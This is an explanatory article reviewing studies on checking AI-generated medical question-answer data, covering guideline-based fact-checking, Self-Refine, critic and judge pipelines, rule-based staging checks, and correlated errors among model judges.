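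On the prostate set, rewriting improved every wrong fact that GPT-4o had flagged and made no true fact false, yet four answers got worse, for reasons that are hard to trace. Vladika and colleagues attribute this to less relevant passages and errors introduced during correction. Given the results for individual facts, the final step may have caused some of the harm, for example by adding a true but less useful statement to an answer that read well without it.

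### Few hallucinations, and many of them missed

MedGemma 27B, an open medical model, detected 80% of hallucinations on the prostate questions, which is the source of the "up to 80%" figure in the study's abstract. GPT-4o detected 50% on the same questions and between 0% and 38% on the other three sets.

All of these rates are based on very few cases. Hallucinations made up about 1% of the 428 facts in GPT-4o's prostate answers, so its 50% rate may mean two out of four. There were so few hallucinations partly because GPT-4o had written the answers from guideline passages. A model that writes question-answer pairs without such passages would probably produce more hallucinations for the checker to find.

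On three of the four sets, GPT-4o's overall sensitivity was higher than its detection rate for either hallucinations or inaccurate statements. The raters also counted missing information and missing context as errors, so the checker must have caught a larger share of those. Such omissions made up about half of all errors on the prostate set. A false gene in a generated pair is an inaccurate statement or a hallucination, and GPT-4o detected 27% to 58% of inaccurate statements.

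MedGemma did better than GPT-4o on the prostate set, with a sensitivity of 83% and a precision of 79%, but medical training didn't help in general. OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model, caught only 33% of the errors in its answers, compared with 61% for the general model Llama 3 70B. Fact-checking made 10% of OpenBioLLM's answers worse and only 4% better. Each model checked its own answers, so some had harder errors to find than others, but the results are still a reason not to choose a checker just because it is labeled as medical.

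### Self-Refine on the same benchmark

For the comparison with Self-Refine, Vladika and colleagues used AMEGA, a benchmark of 20 patient cases from different clinical fields. It has 135 open questions and 1,337 criteria for marking the answers. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the evidence for fact-checking came from the relevant guidelines.

| Model | First answer | After fact-checking | After Self-Refine | Fact-checking minus Self-Refine |
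|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.3 | 27.3 | 28.0 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 17.6 | 19.7 | 19.1 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3 | 20.5 | 20.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.1 | 20.0 | 19.4 | +0.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 | +3.6 |

The differences were statistically significant only for GPT-4o, MedGemma and Llama. Every gain over the first answer was significant, including the gains from Self-Refine, which makes this one of the better results for self-reflection in medicine.

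The difference in question type probably explains much of the contrast with multiple-choice tests, where review barely changed accuracy. A written answer can earn more marks by covering another point, and a model can often add one without first finding a mistake. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, reported a similar divide. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its accuracy on arithmetic problems went from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of the arithmetic cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. Arithmetic accuracy rose by more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

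Fact-checking can correct a wrong dose that Self-Refine would miss, but it starts from statements already in the answer and has no step to find missing topics. Earlier work by AMEGA's developers raised scores just by asking a question again, which also suggests that completeness strongly affects scores on this benchmark. GPT-4o's larger gain from Self-Refine may therefore reflect fuller answers rather than more accurate ones. For a generated question-answer pair, an answer that covers four points correctly is better than one that covers five and gets one wrong.

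The two methods also used unequal amounts of computation. Fact-checking used about ten times as many tokens as the first answer, mostly because checking each of seven facts against seven 512-token passages means reading about 25,000 tokens of guideline text, compared with about 3,600 for the original answer. Self-Refine made a single pass over each answer, although Madaan and colleagues had allowed up to four. By the standard that Huang and colleagues set for reasoning problems, Self-Refine should have been allowed as many tokens as fact-checking. More rounds might have narrowed the gap for the smaller models, or made their answers worse.

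### Model size and the choice of judge

The 2025 version of the study compared only five of the eight models. The two GPT models did better with Self-Refine and the three open models did better with fact-checking, a difference that model size seemed to explain. Vladika and colleagues concluded that small models struggle with long feedback prompts but do well when the work is split into many short calls. Madaan and colleagues similarly found that Vicuna-13B could not reliably write feedback in the required form or follow the feedback it received. Judging a single fact against a few passages is much simpler than criticising a whole answer.

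The three Gemini models added in 2026 fit this explanation less well. They are recent commercial models, yet none gained significantly more from Self-Refine than from fact-checking. The two 27-billion-parameter models also differed, as only MedGemma gained significantly more from fact-checking.

Model size better predicts the gain from fact-checking alone, and smaller models tended to improve more. Vladika and colleagues report a correlation of −0.75 between the logarithm of a model's size and its improvement (P = 0.03), which would correspond to eight models of known size. With so few models, one very small model with a very large gain, such as Llama 3.2 3B, can strongly affect the correlation.

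The choice of judge is another possible explanation. GPT-4o marked every answer, and the models that gained most from Self-Refine were GPT-4o itself (2.9 points) and GPT-4o-mini (1.7 points). The other six gained between 0.7 and 1.5 points. When GPT-4o revises an answer using its own criticism and then marks the result, the answer may score well partly because it has become more like the answers GPT-4o tends to rate highly. Fact-checking changes only the statements it flags, so this effect is likely to be smaller.

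The low Gemini scores are another reason for caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.0 for its first answers, while Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 20.2. Llama is unlikely to know more medicine. Vladika and colleagues suggest that their prompts, written for GPT models, put the Gemini models at a disadvantage. If so, differences between models on this test partly reflect how well the prompts suited them. Comparing the two methods within one model is safer, though the prompts may also have suited one method better than the other.

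A second automatic judge, GPT-4.1, rated the correctness of GPT-4o's prostate answers at 66 out of 100 both before and after fact-checking, although the human rater had found that fact-checking made 20% of them better and 8% worse. Small corrections to a long answer may be hard for a model to reward. Clinicians didn't mark the AMEGA answers, so it is unknown whether they would also have preferred GPT-4o's self-refined answers to its fact-checked ones.

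The result for small models is the most useful one for a hospital that must keep its data on its own computers. Llama 3.2 3B scored 24.6 after fact-checking, close to GPT-4o's 25.4 for its first answers. The hospital would still need good guidelines for the model to search and roughly ten times the computing.

### What an audit of every flagged claim found

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* used much the same design with a different model as the checker. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions without documents. GPT-4.1-mini then split the answers into claims and compared each with passages from four European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote any claims that GPT-4.1-mini refuted. The researchers repeated this three times with each of four search methods, then examined all 606 claims that the checker had refuted on the first pass.

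| What the audit found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was right according to another source, and the guideline text did not contradict it | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Precision was therefore 47%, well below the 66% to 100% that GPT-4o achieved in oncology. A separate model isn't necessarily a better checker, and GPT-4.1-mini was much weaker than the model whose answers it checked. Many of the real errors were also subtle, and 42% of the distinct ones were wrong numerical thresholds.

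Some of the checker's wrong verdicts introduced errors into the answers. After grouping repeated flags of the same claim, the audit found 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly refuted, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors. Of the 59 distinct claims that were actually false, 38 were fully corrected. In the final answers, the checker refuted 49 claims that were in fact wrong, and corrections had introduced 17 of them.

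The researchers report that only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error. This figure counts only errors in claims that the checker still refuted at the end, so it omits errors in claims the checker had accepted. A clinician who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five that were wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. That is roughly one missed error for every four of the 1,920 answers, though the rate could be as low as one in 20 or as high as one in two.

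By the same estimate, the checker's sensitivity was roughly 39%, since it caught 284 false claims and missed about 452. The uncertainty is again large, with a range from 23% to 75%, but the figure is not far below the 46% to 52% that GPT-4o achieved outside its tuning set.

The share of known errors caught rose from around 40% to between 71% and 80% when the checker ran three times and every flag counted. In the oncology result, by contrast, several verdicts per fact lowered sensitivity, probably because the researchers combined the verdicts differently. A majority vote discards an error flagged in only one run, whereas counting every flag keeps it but also adds false alarms. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of models on pancreatic cancer, is stricter than a majority vote and counts a claim as wrong only if both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reject it. That rule suits a benchmark that must not penalise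 correct answers, but it would let more errors into a training set.

### When the guideline is silent or out of date

The 50 claims that were right according to another source show what happens when a reference doesn't cover a statement. They came from 18 distinct claims, and in 11 cases the rewriting weakened the claim until the checker no longer flagged it, which made it safe but less informative. GPT-4.1-mini could also have labeled these claims unverifiable, which would have left them unchanged. In the oncology system, GPT-4o had to label every fact true or false. Testing with questions based on the guidelines doesn't reveal this problem, because the collection always contains the text needed to check them. A developer who generates questions about rare diseases would often encounter it.

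Old guidelines cause a different error. If a model has learned a newer recommendation than the one in the collection, the checker will flag it and the rewrite will restore the old advice. When the collection is newer, as it usually was in cardiology, a flag is useful because a claim from a superseded guideline is wrong for a current test set. The checker can't distinguish these cases unless someone tracks the dates.

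Checking an answer fact by fact can also miss contradictions between facts and errors of emphasis. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) had GPT-4o check medical claims without giving it any guidelines. It agreed with three pharmacists on all 20 short statements about medicines. It did less well when checking its own advice to a woman who might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a fetus. GPT-4o found 13 claims in the advice and rated them all true, while the pharmacists found 16 and rated three of them only mostly true. The advice understated the importance of folic acid. It also told the woman in one place to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test and in another to stop immediately, and GPT-4o missed this even when a separate prompt asked it to look for contradictions.

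Generated question-answer pairs raise another difficulty that existing questions can't reveal. Vladika and colleagues let the checker treat the question as a source, so that it wouldn't reject a patient's age or test results merely because no guideline mentions them. This is sensible when a clinician wrote the question, but a question written by a model may itself contain the error. If a generated question asks how a PTEN mutation causes the heart defects of Noonan syndrome, the question would support an answer that repeats the false link. A developer could avoid this by also splitting the question into facts and checking all of them against the guidelines, except the details of the invented patient.

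## Separate critics, judges and clinicians in building medical question sets

In *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), physicians graded medical examination questions that a model had written from 200 published case reports. They passed 84.5% of the question sets when the model worked alone and 93.0% when a critic reviewed its drafts. The pass rate then fell to 89.5% when a judge screened the finished sets, mostly because of how the researchers counted the sets that the judge rejected.

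### A generator, a critic and a judge

The generator is o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It reads a full case report and writes an opening scenario, then three to six multiple-choice questions that follow the patient from the first visit to long-term care. Each question has ten options.

The critic receives the questions and the same case report. It reviews each question's accuracy and difficulty, and the generator rewrites the set in response. This repeats until the critic rates every question accurate and more than 60% of them difficult. Wang and colleagues discard any set that doesn't meet both criteria within ten rounds.

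The judge compares each question and answer with the case report, then checks whether a test-taker could work out the answer without seeing the report. It accepts or rejects a set but doesn't send it back for changes.

| Who wrote and checked the questions | Passed by physicians (%) | Trivial (%) | Hours per 100 reports | Cost per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 92.5 | 38.5 | 188.9 | $4,534 |
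| Generator | 84.5 | 16.5 | 0.13 | $35 |
| Generator and critic | 93.0 | 5.5 | 0.45 | $222 |
| Generator, critic and judge | 89.5 | 5.5 | 0.55 | $244 |

A question counted as trivial if GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered it correctly. A wrong answer key also makes a question look hard, so a drop in trivial questions can reflect errors rather than greater difficulty. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain the drop here, since the pass rate rose at the same time.

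The critic raised the number of acceptable sets from 169 to 186 out of 200, a gain that would rarely occur by chance. The critic and the generator are both o3, and the critic has no extra information, so its review is close to self-reflection. The result is therefore some of the best evidence for self-reflection on generated medical questions. It is stronger evidence than the Delft thesis, in which no clinician compared the versions with and without review.

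The critic may owe much of its success to its instructions, which are to check whether the question gives enough information, whether it refers to the case report that test-takers can't see, and whether clinical reasoning can rule out each wrong option. A model can find such faults by reading carefully, without any medical knowledge it lacked when writing the question. The pass rates don't show how many of the repaired faults were of this kind and how many were medical errors.

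### Why the judge lowered the pass rate

The pass rate may be lower simply because every set the judge rejected counted as a failure, whether or not it was flawed. The 89.5% rate is 179 of 200 sets. Physicians passed 98.4% of the sets the judge approved, which fits 179 of 182, so the judge seems to have rejected 18. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the lower rate to stricter reviewing. They say the judge's written record, which includes evidence from the case report, helps physicians find subtle flaws.

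If the judge saw the same 186 sound sets and 14 flawed ones as in the comparison without it, and the physicians' standards didn't change, then it rejected 11 of the flawed sets and 7 of the sound ones (sensitivity 79%, specificity 96%). This reduced the share of flawed sets among those left from 7% to 1.6%, so the judge was a good filter even though it lowered the headline figure. This estimate may be too favourable if physicians who saw the judge's record tended to defer to it.

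The full benchmark followed a similar pattern. The judge reduced 2,092 sets to 1,869, and physicians reduced those to 1,822.

The costs in the table leave out this final review, which took 239 physicians about 1,772 hours and cost about $42,300, or nearly $23 per set reviewed. Generating and screening a set costs $2.44, so a reviewed set costs about $25, while a physician-written set costs $45 before anyone else checks it. Generation still saves money, but far less than one would expect from comparing $244 with $4,534.

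### What an expert corrected after an automatic screen

Because o3 wrote the *LiveClin* questions, it may have had an advantage in answering them. Of the 26 models that Wang and colleagues tested, o3 and GPT-5 scored highest. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* avoids this possible advantage by using Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to draft the questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to answer them.

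Using two families makes the test fairer, but it doesn't remove errors from the questions. To remove them, the researchers used an automatic verifier that made four passes over each draft. It compared figures with the source records and checked the format, whether the question was answerable and whether the wording gave away the answer. A separate program rejected questions that shared too many words with earlier ones.

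An internist then approved only 20 of the first 32 questions, and 40 of the final 160 carry an expert's correction. Some corrections may concern wording rather than medicine, so the share of questions that were medically wrong may be less than a quarter. Still, the verifier, which mostly checks form and figures, left a lot for a clinician to correct. The physicians in *LiveClin* rejected only 2.5% of the sets that reached them, but this rate isn't directly comparable because rejecting a set is more drastic than correcting a question.

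Clinicians can also prevent errors by reviewing the prompts before generation begins. For *MeditronFO*, four clinicians reviewed draft prompts and some sample questions. They pointed out that an instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments could exclude appropriate care where resources are scarce, and they asked for more detail about how each patient's illness developed. Correcting a prompt improves every question written from it, which matters for a project that generated about 340,000 question-answer pairs.

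### Eight attempts to match a label

*MeditronFO* has too many pairs for clinicians to read them all, so the developers used a model to check them. The open model gpt-oss-120b writes a multiple-choice question and the answer that serves as its gold label. The same model then answers the question up to eight times, and the developers drop the question only if no attempt matches the label.

If the model gives the labelled answer with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the question survives with probability

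1 − (1 − *p*)⁸

A label the model reaches only 20% of the time passes the test with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 0.83. Under SAGE's self-consistency rule, the same label would pass about 10% of the time. Even random guessing among four options would reach the label at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time, so the test removes few labels except those the model almost never chooses.

The lenient rule keeps correct answers that the model has difficulty reaching, which a majority vote would tend to discard. When the label is wrong, however, the rule can make the training data worse, because the developers may discard several correct explanations and train the model on one that argues for the wrong label.

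The test removed 7.7% of the multiple-choice questions that the model had based on existing ones and 8.2% of those it had written from guidelines. In most of these cases, every recorded attempt gave the same answer, which differed from the label, suggesting the label was a mistake. But the test also removed 8.4% of the questions with human-written labels. An answer may fail to match because the label is wrong or because the question is too hard for the model, and the test doesn't distinguish between these causes.

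Two other models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, then screened 200 items from each of the project's four training sets, one of which consists of existing questions. Weighted by the size of each set, Gemini flagged 12.2% of the items and Gemma 9.7%. At those rates, between 52,000 and 65,000 of the roughly 534,000 items in the full collection would be flagged. The developers left the flagged items in and suggest filtering them in future work.

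These percentages are a poor estimate of how many items are wrong. In the clinician's audit of earlier items, Gemini used the same rule and flagged about a third of the items the clinician had accepted. At that rate, it would have flagged far more than 12.2% of the final collection. The audit's error rates therefore don't apply to the final collection, perhaps because it includes existing questions and the developers had replaced truncated answers. The models also miss real errors. Each found only one of the four hallucinations in the audit.

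The two models often disagreed as well. Gemini flagged 24% of the synthetic patient cases and Gemma only 9%, although both models come from Google.

### Checks that use fixed rules

Some medical errors break a rule that a program can test. In cancer staging, for example, codes for the tumour (T), lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M) determine the overall stage. In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models write 512 records of invented lung cancer patients, then applied three such checks in sequence. A developer could apply similar checks to the facts in a generated case, although the study's records are not question-answer pairs.

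| Check | Requirement | Records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Every required field is complete | 148 of 512 |
| Vocabulary | At least one term appears in SNOMED CT, the clinical terminology | 24 of 364 |
| Staging logic | The codes are consistent, so distant spread means stage IV | 0 of 340 |

The staging check rejected nothing because the structure check had already removed every record that would have failed it. Those records all came from ClinicalCamel, a model that was trained on clinical text and often left out required fields. In a batch with no checks, 20.1% of the records broke the staging rules. A missing stage also counted as a violation, so some of these violations were probably omissions rather than contradictions. A developer whose model fills in every field but gets the staging wrong would need the staging check.

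The rules compare only the coded fields, so they can miss errors in the text. A record could pass with a code for no lymph node involvement even if its narrative describes cancer in the lymph nodes. The vocabulary check would also pass the PTEN pair, because Noonan syndrome is a recognised term.

Challa and colleagues then trained a small model on the records from each version of the process and tested it on 737 real lung cancer reports. None of the models did better than always choosing the most common code. Removing invalid records did not clearly improve the results, although each version had only one training run. The invented records may have been too uniform to prepare a model for real reports.

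All three checks are rule-based, so the experiment can't compare rules with a model's judgement. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) makes that comparison for AI agents that look up laboratory results and place orders. The researchers planted faults in records of the agents' work. A rule-based checker caught 71% of them, a majority vote of model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

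If the rules and the judges missed faults independently, both would miss 3.8% of them (0.29 × 0.13). The share that both missed was about 3%, so the faults that escaped the rules were no harder than average for the judges to catch. The original grader had the reference answers and caught 91% of faults overall. It still accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check, so a grader with an answer key can miss mistakes in how the agent reached its answer.

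A program could check any gene that a generated question-answer pair names as a cause of Noonan syndrome against Roberts's list. It would flag PTEN every time, if someone had written the rule and kept the list up to date.

### Using a different model as the verifier

*Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* presents MedSynVQA, a set of 13,087 questions about medical images. To test whether its verifier improved the questions, the researchers trained two small models on 5,000 questions at a time. GLM-4.5V wrote all the questions in the table, and each score is an average over six tests.

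| Verifier | 3-billion-parameter model (%) | 7-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.72 | 57.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a different model | 55.85 | 57.56 |
| GLM-4.5V, the model that wrote the questions | 54.59 | 58.08 |

Verification by a different model raised the larger model's average by 0.23 points, while self-verification raised it by 0.75. For the smaller model, the separate verifier did better, and self-verification left the score slightly below that of unverified questions. The researchers say that a separate verifier makes the process more robust, but these results don't show a consistent advantage. Differences of about a point are also hard to interpret, because doubling the number of verified questions from 5,000 to 10,000 lowered the smaller model's score by 0.82 points, although more data would normally help.

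The scoring system may partly explain the small effect. After a question met the essential requirements, it needed almost full marks on qualities such as concise wording and options of similar length. This step removed 9,816 of 22,903 questions. Many of those may have been medically correct, so the verifier could have mostly filtered for qualities that matter little for training. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the trained models, so their results don't show how many false answers the verifier removed.

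### Errors that different models share

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges, warns that a GPT judge may give high marks to GPT-written clinical text because neither model recognises the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among models that were individually accurate, so a second model from another developer may still repeat the first model's errors if both are highly accurate.

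Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with judges that chose the better of two answers to general, non-medical questions. They summarised a group of judges by the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

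GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at about 92% on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were therefore equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one of them alone. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two checkers each miss 8% of 1,000 wrong question-answer pairs, both would miss about 6 of the same pairs if their errors were independent, but about 49 at 7.7 times that rate.

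Mistakes in the reference labels could explain some of this correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge that chooses the better answer is counted as making the same error, and such cases make up a larger share of the errors counted against accurate judges. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors barely changed the correlation for the ten small-model judges, but this is less reassuring for judges that make so few errors of their own.

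When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The small models averaged only 66% accuracy, but their errors had little in common with those of the leading models.

Even different kinds of models may not judge independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also made nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised decision models it tested. The researchers couldn't determine whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or unclear marking conventions.

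Shared errors can also make a panel of models reject good questions. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists reviewed the reference answers to 80 difficult items based on cancer guidelines. Every model had failed nine of these items, but both oncologists considered the reference answers to those nine correct or at least arguable. A developer who kept only questions that at least one model answered correctly would have discarded all nine.

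In the cardiology experiment, GPT-5.4 reviewed all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had refuted, using the same guideline passages. It repeated 113 of GPT-4.1-mini's 235 mistaken refutations. Requiring both models to refute a claim would raise precision from 47% to 61%, but it would miss 50 of the 284 real errors that GPT-4.1-mini had caught. The models may share mistakes because they come from the same family or because they saw the same passages. Using a judge from another family, with its own search, would test independence better.

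Disagreement between the models was still useful for deciding what a clinician should review. GPT-5.4 disputed only 11 of 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted. In a blind review, the clinician found three errors among those 11 claims and two among 89 drawn from the rest. At these rates, the undisputed claims would contain about two thirds of the errors that GPT-4.1-mini missed, because there are so many more of them. That estimate rests on five errors, but it is a good reason for clinicians to review a sample of the claims on which the models agree.
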